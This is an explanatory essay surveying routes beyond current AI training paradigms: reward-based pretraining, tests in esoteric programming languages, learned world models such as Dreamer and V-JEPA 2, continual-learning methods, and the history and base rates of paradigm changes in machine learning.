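Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical change in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They suspect that predicting human text gives a model habits that later RL can't undo. Text usually contains the results of reasoning without the steps, so a model can lower its loss by learning which symbols tend to appear together. It may learn where the plus signs go in a list of sums, for example, without learning to add.

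They propose training a model to reason by RL from random weights, before it learns any language. The model would start with artificial puzzles that use few symbols, which makes early successes more likely. With ten symbols, a random five-symbol answer is right once in 100,000 attempts on average, compared with once in 10^25 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The puzzles would gradually become harder and use more symbols. Developers would then keep the network's middle layers, retrain the outer ones for language, and store facts in a separate memory that the model learns to search.

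Nobody knows whether reasoning learned on puzzles would transfer to language. Han and colleagues point out that developers often train models on code before language, and that a network with random middle layers can learn simple arithmetic when only its outer layers are trained. They also acknowledge that RL from scratch may be too expensive, that badly chosen puzzles could limit a model as much as human text does, and that knowledge and reasoning may be impossible to separate. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup instead of a metal one may be reasoning or just remembering.

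In one experiment, Han and colleagues made a comparison that was missing from DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero. On a 9-by-9 Go board, they trained one agent by RL alone. They trained others first to imitate top players and then by RL, with a penalty for diverging from the imitation policy. The RL-only agent won 66 percent of its games against an agent with a weak penalty and 92 percent against one with a strong penalty.

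This is better evidence against the penalty than against imitation. Han and colleagues expect that both approaches could reach the same policy with unlimited training and no penalty. They argue that language models need the penalty because they would otherwise learn to earn reward with gibberish. DeepMind found the opposite of the Go result in StarCraft, where the penalty made the agent much stronger and RL without human data barely worked. Unlike small-board Go, language is not easy to explore by trial and error.

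Their experiment with a language model also leaves the main question open. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to recognize perpendicular vectors. RL alone raised its test score from 89 to 93 percent, while fine-tuning on answers without working before RL lowered it to 80. This suggests that training on answers alone can hurt performance, but it doesn't test RL from scratch, because both versions started from a model pretrained on text.

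### The test of unfamiliar programming languages

Han and colleagues drew their main evidence that current models reason poorly from tests in two deliberately strange programming languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Befunge programs run in any direction across a grid. Both can express any algorithm but rarely appear in training data. The models received the full rules and worked examples, then had to write programs for tasks that are easy in Python.

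GPT-4o never copied a five-character string correctly in Brainfuck, while o1 succeeded 95 percent of the time. Neither could reliably sort five items, and neither could calculate factorials in Befunge. The copying result counts against the idea of a trap, because o1 also learned from text before it received extensive RL. Han and colleagues themselves think this RL probably contributed to its better results.

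Newer models at first seemed to have the same weakness. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems that the best models solve perfectly in Python, and asked models to solve them in five unusual programming languages. No model solved more than about 11 percent in any of these languages. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages, but let them work as agents that could save files and test their programs any number of times. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

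| How the model worked | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, from the documentation | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Up to five rounds with error messages | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| As an agent with tools | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. After Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed with a 1,884-character program, it wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. Nobody had suggested this method. When the researchers prohibited it, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

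On Brainfuck and Befunge, the agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem back into a familiar one, which a defender of Han and colleagues could cite. But finding such a route is also a form of adaptive reasoning, and even without it the agents solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems. China's Kimi K2.5 adapted less well, averaging only 11 percent on this test even though it scored close to the other agents on a standard programming benchmark.

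The best models pretrained on text can now apply what they know to an unfamiliar setting if they are allowed to experiment, so the test no longer supports the claim that such models can't. A model trained by reward from the start might still need fewer attempts or less help from Python, but Han and colleagues have not built one.

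## Experiments with learned world models and with learning after deployment

The coding agents that solved problems in Brainfuck could test their programs freely, and their weights did not change as they worked. Most work leaves less room for trial and error and requires lasting learning. A robot learning to handle dishes may break some with each attempt, and an employee who forgot each week's lessons would never master a job. Researchers who think that pretraining and RL leave something out most often want to add a learned world model, in which an agent can practice without acting in the real world, or continual learning, which would let it keep what it learns on the job.

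### Practice inside a prediction

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent made of three networks that train together while it plays. The world model compresses each screen image into a short code. It learns to use the codes and actions so far to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. It also learns to rebuild the image from the code, which makes the code retain useful information. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the actor chooses what to do.

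The actor learns entirely from imagined play. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor and the world model together produce about 15 steps without touching the game. In simplified form, the value of such an attempt is

R = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + … + γᴴ · v

where H is the number of imagined steps, v is the critic's estimate for the point where they end, and γ is 0.997, so later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the agent imagines earning 1 point at the sixth step, and the critic values the end point at 2. The attempt is then worth 0.985 + 1.912, or about 2.9. If the critic had expected 2.5 at the start, the attempt went 0.4 better than expected, and training makes those actions more likely. This is the policy-gradient rule with the critic as the baseline, applied to events that never happened.

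Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on finding a diamond in the game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The player must gather wood, make tools, and use each tool to reach the material for the next one, in a world that is different every time. The 15 steps that DreamerV3 imagines last less than a second in Minecraft, so the agent relies on its critic to estimate nearly all later rewards. The critic's estimates also cover only a short period, because a reward one minute away counts for less than 3 percent of an immediate one. The agent therefore depended on intermediate rewards, one point for each of 12 milestones from the first log to the diamond.

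Ten DreamerV3 agents each played 100 million steps, about 58 days of game time, without recordings of human play. Training took nine days on a single processor. All ten found at least one diamond during training, while agents trained with three standard RL methods found none. But by the end of training, the DreamerV3 agents found a diamond in only 0.4 percent of their games. The researchers had also made the game easier by letting the agents craft items with single commands and break blocks more quickly.

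Another of their tests bears on the dispute over prediction and reward. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the rewards or the image reconstruction from shaping the world model's codes. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. DreamerV3 is an RL agent, but it learned to represent its surroundings mostly through self-supervised prediction, as LeCun's cake analogy would suggest. MuZero, by contrast, shaped its internal states by predicting rewards, values and moves.

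### Learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 had to play the real game to collect data for its world model, but its successor, Dreamer 4, did not play it until its final test. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) trained Dreamer 4 in three phases, using 2,541 hours of human play that OpenAI had paid contractors to record, including every mouse movement and key press.

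1. A Transformer-based world model with 2 billion weights learned to predict the video, given the player's actions.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it to imitate the players' actions and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks.
3. The agent practiced by RL inside the world model, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy.

A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this sequence to the training of language models. A language model acts as both the policy and the world model, since it generates the actions and the text that follows from them.

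In 1,000 games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 percent of the time and an iron one 29 percent of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of games. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, and the resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games. OpenAI's earlier agent, which had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, rarely got beyond wooden sticks when it trained only on recordings. Dreamer 4 was also better than the Gemma agent before the third phase, when both had only imitated people. Predicting Minecraft video therefore taught Dreamer 4 more about playing Minecraft than Gemma's much broader pretraining taught the Gemma agent, though Dreamer 4 had the advantage of specializing in one game.

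The rates at which the two Dreamers obtained diamonds aren't comparable. Dreamer 4 had twice as much time per game and could learn from human examples, but it had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Dreamer 4's result matters more for robotics, where a partly trained agent can damage itself or its surroundings.

Most video on the internet shows what happened without recording which buttons or muscles caused it. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained versions of the world model on all the video but included the players' actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model achieved 85 percent of the possible improvement on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. When the actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still predicted their effects fairly well in two other regions with very different scenery, for which its training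 data included only video. A world model may thus be able to learn mostly from video without actions and need relatively little data on what its own actions do.

The model's memory is a serious weakness. It covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. A person playing inside the imagined game completed 14 of 16 short tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model.

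### Generated worlds as training grounds

A model of Minecraft is useful only for Minecraft, but Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, generates a new world from a text description and lets a person or agent move around in it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that it produces 24 frames a second, that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that its memory of what it has shown goes back about a minute. The agent can do little in these worlds except move around, and Genie 3 has trouble simulating interactions between several characters. Its successor, Genie 4, appeared as a research preview in October 2026 and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Genie 4 also adds sound, better physics and people whose movements a user can direct.

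*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, used Genie 3 to train an agent. The agent is a small version of Google's Gemini language model that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it first on human play and then by RL on tasks with checkable results. Without this training, the small version of Gemini succeeded at 3.2 percent of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 percent, even with carefully written prompts. Pretraining on text and images had given Gemini knowledge about such worlds but very little ability to act in them.

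SIMA 2 then practiced in places it had never seen, without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The team trained SIMA 2 on its scored attempts and repeated the process. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and by the end it succeeded at all of them. Its average score passed that of experienced human players.

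Those scores came from the same kind of judge that SIMA 2 had trained to satisfy, so some of the improvement could reflect the judge's mistakes. A separate test is more convincing. After practicing on tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed a person's instructions to build a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 could.

The team repeated the method in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practiced in city scenes and improved on nearly every task there, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. Game designers didn't build these worlds and programmers didn't write their rewards, which partly removes two of the obstacles that kept game-playing methods from spreading. But most of the tasks were to find something and walk to it. An agent can't learn to repair a pump in a world where it can't hold a wrench, and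 scores based on video don't show whether the repair would have worked on a real pump.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun thinks that generating worlds frame by frame is the wrong way to understand them. A driver needs to anticipate other cars but not the movement of every leaf, as he puts it in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, and a model that tries to predict such unpredictable details will waste much of its capacity. He proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns its input into an abstract representation and makes its predictions there. In the video version, the quantity that training pushes down is

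loss = | P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

Here y is a video and x is the same video with parts hidden. The encoder E turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and the predictor P uses these to estimate the numbers for the hidden parts. The target numbers come from Ē, a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the encoder. Without a precaution like this, the network could give every video the same representation, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a move from "generative" to "predictive" learning, because the model learns which parts of the future are predictable and relevant and does not reconstruct the rest.

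LeCun also objects that errors accumulate in models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, only 37 percent of 1,000-token answers would be correct. The calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero often do. JEPA's errors also accumulate when it predicts several steps ahead.

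In LeCun's full design, an agent predicts the results of many possible actions and searches for a sequence that achieves its goal within set safety limits. The best test of this idea is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on at Meta before he left to found AMI Labs. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a smaller network to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the encoder's representation. The smaller network was trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, without rewards or labels showing which attempts succeeded.

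To use the arm, the researchers gave the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicted the outcomes of 800 possible movements and kept those whose predicted representation came closest to that of the picture. It refined the choice ten times, made the movement, looked again and repeated the process. The researchers tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data and compared the system with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating human operators.

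| Task | Octo, cup / box | V-JEPA 2, cup / box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move it while holding it | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick it up and put it elsewhere | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

V-JEPA 2 learned from far fewer robot recordings than Octo, so this is good evidence that training on ordinary video helps a robot. The system also chose its actions by prediction and search alone, which suggests that an agent with a good enough world model can do some tasks without RL. However, the tasks were simple, and each laboratory ran ten trials of each. For the last task, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

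The comparison with a generative model is less conclusive. In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues used Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, for the same kind of planning. Cosmos never managed to pick up an object and put it elsewhere, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80 percent of the time with the cup and 50 percent with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. But Cosmos's failures don't rule out generating video as an approach, because it had fewer options to choose from and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

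Developers of generative models reply that generating a coherent video requires simulating a coherent world. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* gives the example of a video generator that, given a photograph of hands holding a jar, produces the movements needed to open it. The argument resembles Sutskever's about the detective novel and has the same weakness, because a video can look right when the physics is wrong. The article also notes that a video of a shop omits smells and anything out of view, such as a broken freezer or the contents of the next aisle.

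Generated video has practical advantages too. Gemini could score SIMA 2's attempts in Genie 3 by watching the video, and a person can play inside Dreamer 4's world model to look for mistakes. A JEPA representation can't be watched in this way. Another problem with discarding details before the task is known is that some of them may be needed later. For example, a robot that prunes hedges needs the positions of leaves.

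The two sides differ less in practice than their arguments suggest. Dreamer 4 predicts in a compressed code, as JEPA does, and differs mainly in requiring that the code can be turned back into an image. It runs in real time on one processor, so a generative model doesn't have to be as slow as Cosmos was. DreamerV3's dependence on image reconstruction is evidence that reconstruction helps, but that experiment didn't include a version trained to predict abstract representations in the way LeCun proposes.

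### Why networks forget and why they stop learning

A world model lets an agent practice before it acts, but doesn't by itself let the agent keep learning afterward. David Silver, whose new company is trying to build a system that never stops learning, considers this ability essential. So does Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found Core Automation. Tworek argues in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* that people have no separate learning mode, and that models will remain limited until they too learn directly from what they encounter.

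Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because new learning overwrites old. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, both starting at 0, and its output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. For task A, the output must be 2 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both weights equally, to 1 and 1. For task B, the output must be 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on B alone lowers the first weight to 0 but doesn't change the second, because the second input is 0. This solves task B, but the output for task A falls from 2 to 1. Training on a mixture of the two tasks would find weights of 0 and 2, which solve both.

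Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is to keep mixing in old data. SIMA 2's developers mixed game recordings with some of Gemini's pretraining data and still measured losses in other abilities. The table gives the change in each score relative to the original Gemini model.

| Test | After imitating human play | After RL as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
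| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, and they are minor compared with those of robot models that lose the ability to hold a conversation. But a company is unlikely to accept an assistant that loses a fifth of its science score each time it learns a new kind of work.

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on early tasks to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Forgetting can't explain this drop, because the researchers tested the network only on the task it had just practiced.

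A new network starts with small random weights, so its units respond to many different things. Over long training, some units stop responding to any input, and the training rule can't revive them because it adjusts a unit only when the unit affects the output. Other units become near copies of each other, and the weights grow so large that each update makes little difference. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by continually resetting a very small share of the least useful units to new random values. Their networks were small, and a large language model might go through many updates before having the same problem. But their result shows that the standard method for training a network once, which works well for that purpose, can fail if training continues indefinitely.

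### Designs for lasting learning

Sutton's answer is a complete agent design called OaK, for options and knowledge, which he presented in August 2025. Every part of it learns all the time, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. The agent builds more abstract ideas in a cycle of five steps. It might first identify a useful feature, such as whether a door is open. It then sets itself the subtask of opening the door, learns how to do it, learns to predict the result, and uses that prediction to plan. Opening doors then becomes a single step in larger plans, which bring the agent to new features.

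OaK addresses a weakness of DreamerV3, whose imagined practice covered less than a second at a time. An agent that can predict the result of "open the door" can plan over minutes without predicting every frame. But Sutton presented only an outline. OaK depends on deep networks that learn continually without losing old skills or plasticity, and he acknowledged that nobody yet has a reliable way to build them.

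Google researchers led by Ali Behrouz took a more limited step in *Nested Learning* later that year. An ordinary Transformer in use has only two forms of memory: the text in front of it, which changes with every token, and its weights, which never change. Behrouz and colleagues built Hope, a model with blocks of weights that update at several speeds in between, so that some adapt quickly and others preserve what the model learned long ago. At up to 1.3 billion weights, Hope predicted text better than a standard Transformer of the same size and found facts in long documents better than several rival designs. These tests cover learning within a document, and learning a job over several months might be much harder.

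SEAL, from a group at MIT, keeps the ordinary network and has the model write its own training material. Given a new passage, the model writes notes on its implications, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on those notes. They then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it again. RL rewards the notes that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write notes that are more useful for training. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the passages alone gave 33.5 percent correct answers. After RL, fine-tuning on its own notes gave 47.0 percent, slightly more than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

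SEAL is one of the closest combinations of the two methods, using prediction to store knowledge and reward to choose what is worth storing. It is slow because the researchers must train and test a copy of the model to score each set of notes. It also does not prevent forgetting, since the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it took in new ones.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, published by Shenfeld and colleagues in January 2026, describes a method that reduces forgetting by training a model on answers it writes itself. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives a question with a worked demonstration, while the student receives only the question and writes an answer. At every token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For example, if the student gives the right next step a probability of 0.1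 and the teacher, with the demonstration, gives it 0.6, training raises the student's probability.

This provides feedback on every token, as pretraining does, but on text the model wrote itself, as in RL. Chu and colleagues' card and navigation tests had already suggested that a model preserves old abilities better when it learns from its own attempts than when it learns by imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method taught new skills better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting. They also found that a single model could learn several skills in turn. The method works only if the model can already use a demonstration in its prompt well, so it helped small models less. It also needs someone to provide the demonstrations.

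### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) uses the lack of continual learning to question the whole effort to scale up RL. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write example problems, and buy simulated workplaces in which models learn to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this makes little sense if AGI is near, because models that will soon learn on the job as people do don't need to be taught each skill beforehand. He argues that without such learning AGI is not near, because nobody can list in advance everything a job requires.

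Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agrees, but points out that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist does a hundred other small tasks each day. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training program for each task.

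The dilemma is weaker as an argument about what companies believe. A skill that earns money for a year may be worth teaching even if a better learner will make that work unnecessary the next year. Companies that are unsure when continual learning will arrive would also teach skills now while working on continual learning. Patel considers a related reply, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but not for knowledge specific to one company, which he thinks people underestimate.

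A commenter on the essay questioned the other half of the dilemma, that a model whose weights stay fixed can't learn a job. With enough varied training, a model might work out an unfamiliar situation as it goes and keep notes for later. Developers could meanwhile update its weights every month or week instead of every few months.

The 2026 tests with strange programming languages support the first part of this reply, since GPT-5.4 went from failing almost every problem to solving almost all of them once it could experiment and save files. Kimi K2.5 did far worse, so this ability depends on how a model was trained, and developers may be able to keep improving it. SIMA 2 provides a simple example of note-taking. When Gemini Pro directs the agent, it regularly writes itself a summary, which lets it follow a plan for longer than its view of recent events would allow.

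These examples cover single tasks, while Patel is concerned with months of work. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill the K2 flagship's 512,000-token limit in about ten hours, so it would have to keep anything older in its notes. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as who approves an invoice, but less well for skills that people can't put into words. Recognizing a macrophage may be one of those skills, although the agent could also save example images. More frequent retraining could build such skills into the weights, but training a separate version for each laboratory would bring back the problem of forgetting.

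The same reader suggested that AI systems could make up for learning less efficiently by running many copies. Suppose a person learns a job in 1,000 hours and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. If 10,000 copies do the job at once and pool what they learn, each needs to work only 100 hours. This works for jobs that many people do in much the same way. It doesn't help with learning the customs of a single laboratory or, in the reader's own example, winning a war, because the copies can't gain experience in a thousand different wars at once. Patel also imagines agents that bring their lessons back to a shared model, but expects the millionth agent working as a consultant to add little new.

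Patel predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people would take another 5 to 10 years. He compares this to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers have been improving since. The reader thinks automated research could compress 5 to 15 years of such work into 1 to 3. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build it, but they would not have to do so alone if they made human researchers much faster. If the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic applied to this problem and stayed constant, ten years of work would take five. Finishing it in two would require a fivefold acceleration.

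## What earlier paradigm changes in machine learning suggest

Patel based his forecast for continual learning on how models had earlier developed the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Machine learning has been through much larger changes, and people on every side of the dispute cite them as evidence. But there have been only a handful, and they support more than one conclusion.

### From hand-written rules to reasoning models

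Most early AI researchers thought that intelligence meant manipulating symbols by logical rules, so people had to write down the knowledge a program needed. Results in speech recognition weakened this belief. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, a US military research agency. Some entrants built their programs around knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate how likely each sound is to follow another. The statistical programs did much more computation and won, and over the next few decades statistical methods became dominant in language processing. Logic is still used in narrower roles, including the proof checkers that AI systems now use in mathematics.

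Statistical learning still needed people to decide which features of the data a program should use. In computer vision, researchers described each patch of a photograph by the directions of its edges, and the program learned only to classify the descriptions. Most of these researchers considered neural networks with many layers too slow to compute and theoretically inelegant, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). In 2012 a network called AlexNet entered a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Few mainstream researchers had expected this. By 2013 deep learning had its own conference. AlexNet's training method dated from the 1980s, and the practice of testing programs on labeled data they had not seen came from statistical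 learning.

Deep reinforcement learning followed almost at once. In the 1990s a program had taught itself backgammon with a small neural network, but researchers struggled to repeat the success on other problems, and theorists had found cases in which such training never converges. In 2013 DeepMind showed that a single network design could learn seven Atari games from the screen image. It beat earlier methods at six of them and a human expert at three. It used a learning rule from 1989 and the same general kind of network as AlexNet. After AlphaGo, many people who hoped to build general AI expected it to come from agents trained with deep reinforcement learning.

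OpenAI was among them. In 2016 it released Universe, software in which agents learned to use games and websites through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Karpathy, who worked on the project, told Patel in 2025 that it came far too early. Agents that clicked at random almost never earned a reward, and they lacked the knowledge that agents built on pretrained language models now have.

Meanwhile, language researchers generally assumed that each task needed its own labeled data and often its own kind of network. OpenAI published the first GPT in June 2018, the same month it presented OpenAI Five. It had pretrained a network of 117 million weights on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for each task, and the results beat the best known ones on 9 of 12 tests. In 2020, GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The training objective, predicting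 the next word, was old. IBM's speech researchers had introduced perplexity, a measure of how well a model makes such predictions, in 1977. Pachocki now proposes using the same measure to limit AI.

In 2022, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. After GPT-3, making models bigger had seemed the obvious way to make them more useful. OpenAI's o1, also trained with RL, later averaged 74 percent on the AIME 2024 competition, where GPT-4o had averaged 12 percent. That result challenged the view, still held by many researchers after InstructGPT, that RL mainly adjusted a model's manner. Both changes kept pretraining and drew on earlier work on games, since OpenAI used the same RL algorithm, PPO, for OpenAI Five and InstructGPT.

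### Replacement and absorption

People who expect the present paradigm to be replaced can cite the abandonment of hand-written rules. Nobody now builds a leading speech recognizer from a linguist's account of the vocal tract, and Sutton observes that vision researchers have discarded edge-based descriptions. On this view, pretraining on human text will be replaced next.

The changes since 2012 fit that reading less well. Deep RL lost its place as the favored route to general AI within about seven years, but came back as a stage in training language models. Neural networks had also fallen out of favor before AlexNet. The history therefore gives some reason to expect a new paradigm to take over parts of the old ones. A reasoning model that proves theorems already combines parts from every period.

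| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Program that checks each proof | Hand-written logic |
| Next-token loss | Statistical speech recognition |
| Many-layered network running on graphics processors | Deep learning |
| Learning from the results of its own attempts | Reinforcement learning |

A list of surviving methods leaves out those that disappeared, so it makes integration look more natural than it was. Leading speech systems no longer use hidden Markov models, and leading language models no longer use LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before the Transformer. In these few cases, training objectives and learning rules lasted longer than particular network designs and hand-made components. If that continues, prediction and reward will probably both outlast the Transformer, and the present order of training stages will be easier to change than either.

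*Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) offers another pattern, in which each stage removes a bottleneck left by the previous one. Expert systems needed people to write down knowledge. Early machine learning removed much of that work but needed people to choose features, and deep learning then had to be customized for each use. Generative pretraining greatly reduced the customizing. Today the comparable human work is writing tasks and scoring rules for RL, which Patel complained about. If the pattern holds, a new method would make most of that work unnecessary, though predicting the method is harder than identifying the bottleneck.

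### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, then stopped helping, and those programs eventually lost to general methods that used far more computation. In 1997, a program that relied on deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later.

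Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, or about 3,300 over 20 years. A method benefits from this growth only if it can use the extra computation, and Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that can.

Both camps cite the essay. Supporters of pretraining see GPT as a perfect example of its argument, because a simple objective kept producing better models as developers added computing power. Sutton sees language models as another attempt to put human knowledge into a machine, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

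The essay's own examples give supporters of pretraining a good reply. The statistical speech programs learned from recordings of people, and the vision networks learned from photographs labeled by people. Sutton counts both as victories for general methods. His evidence is therefore against knowledge that researchers design into a program, not against learning from human data. His closing argument is closer to his later position, since he asks for "agents that can discover like we can" rather than ones that contain what people have discovered.

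The present dispute depends on which method can keep using more computation. The supply of human text limits pretraining, and the supply of tasks and rewards limits RL. People still design most of those tasks and rewards, as they did for OpenAI Five, and by the standard of *The Bitter Lesson* these designs are also built-in human knowledge.

The essay also draws only on successes. A fair test would include general methods that used a lot of computation and failed, such as OpenAI's Universe. Agents with a general learning rule and a huge range of tasks made no real progress until they could start from a model of human text. The lesson also doesn't predict when a general method will win, which took 20 years longer in Go than in chess.

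### The hardware lottery

Cheaper computation helps some general methods more than others. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can also look like a failure for years because the hardware of its time runs it badly.

AlexNet is a standard example of a method that benefited from existing hardware. It ran on two graphics processors made for video games, which are good at doing many identical calculations at once. The Transformer also benefited from such hardware because it can process all the tokens of a text together during training, while an LSTM must process them in order, which leaves much of the processor idle.

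Success then influences the next generation of chips. Hooker argues that specialized hardware makes unusual ideas increasingly hard to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to generative AI and warns that chips designed for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and refines it in several passes. Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for expected machines before these are widely available, which would create a market for the machines.

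Some candidates for the next paradigm need bigger hardware changes than others. RL during pretraining would use the same networks and chips as today, although writing out thoughts one token at a time uses the chips less efficiently. Continual learning would be harder to accommodate, because a company can now answer many users at once with one copy of a model's weights, and it would lose much of that efficiency if every customer's copy learned different things. Artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, another possibility in *From AGI to ASI*, would work best on chips that hardly anyone uses now. The hardware lottery therefore favors a change that keeps most of the existing system, whether or not it is the best one.

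### How likely another change is

The simplest way to turn this history into a forecast is to assume that paradigm changes arrive at random at a constant average rate. If n changes happened in the past T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

P = 1 − e^(−n·t/T)

Four changes in 40 years is an average of one every ten years. At that rate, the expected number over the next five years is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. A different list of changes would give a very different answer.

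| Changes counted | Number | Period | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rules to statistics, then to deep learning | 2 | 70 years | 13% |
| Statistical learning, deep networks, generative pretraining, RL on language models | 4 | 40 years | 39% |
| Deep networks, deep RL, generative pretraining, RLHF, reasoning models | 5 | 14 years | 83% |

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the shortest list, with only three foundational paradigms: symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning. By that count, everything from AlexNet to the reasoning models of 2026 belongs to a single paradigm.

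The results would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on the list. With only four events in 40 years, a standard 90 percent confidence interval for the rate implies a chance between 16 and 68 percent. The 83 percent figure is also too high because the 14-year period starts with AlexNet, one of the changes it counts. Leaving AlexNet out lowers the chance to 76 percent.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. AI has far more researchers and money than in 1990, which should make discoveries more frequent. But both are concentrated on one approach, which could make departures from it rarer. People also recognize new paradigms late. The first GPT did well on language tests in 2018, but few people treated it as the start of an era. The next paradigm could already exist as a small experiment that looks no more important than others.

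The base rate of paradigm changes is evidence about whether another will happen, not about whether AGI requires one. A new paradigm could make AI cheaper after the old one had reached AGI, or several new paradigms could follow one another without any of them reaching it.

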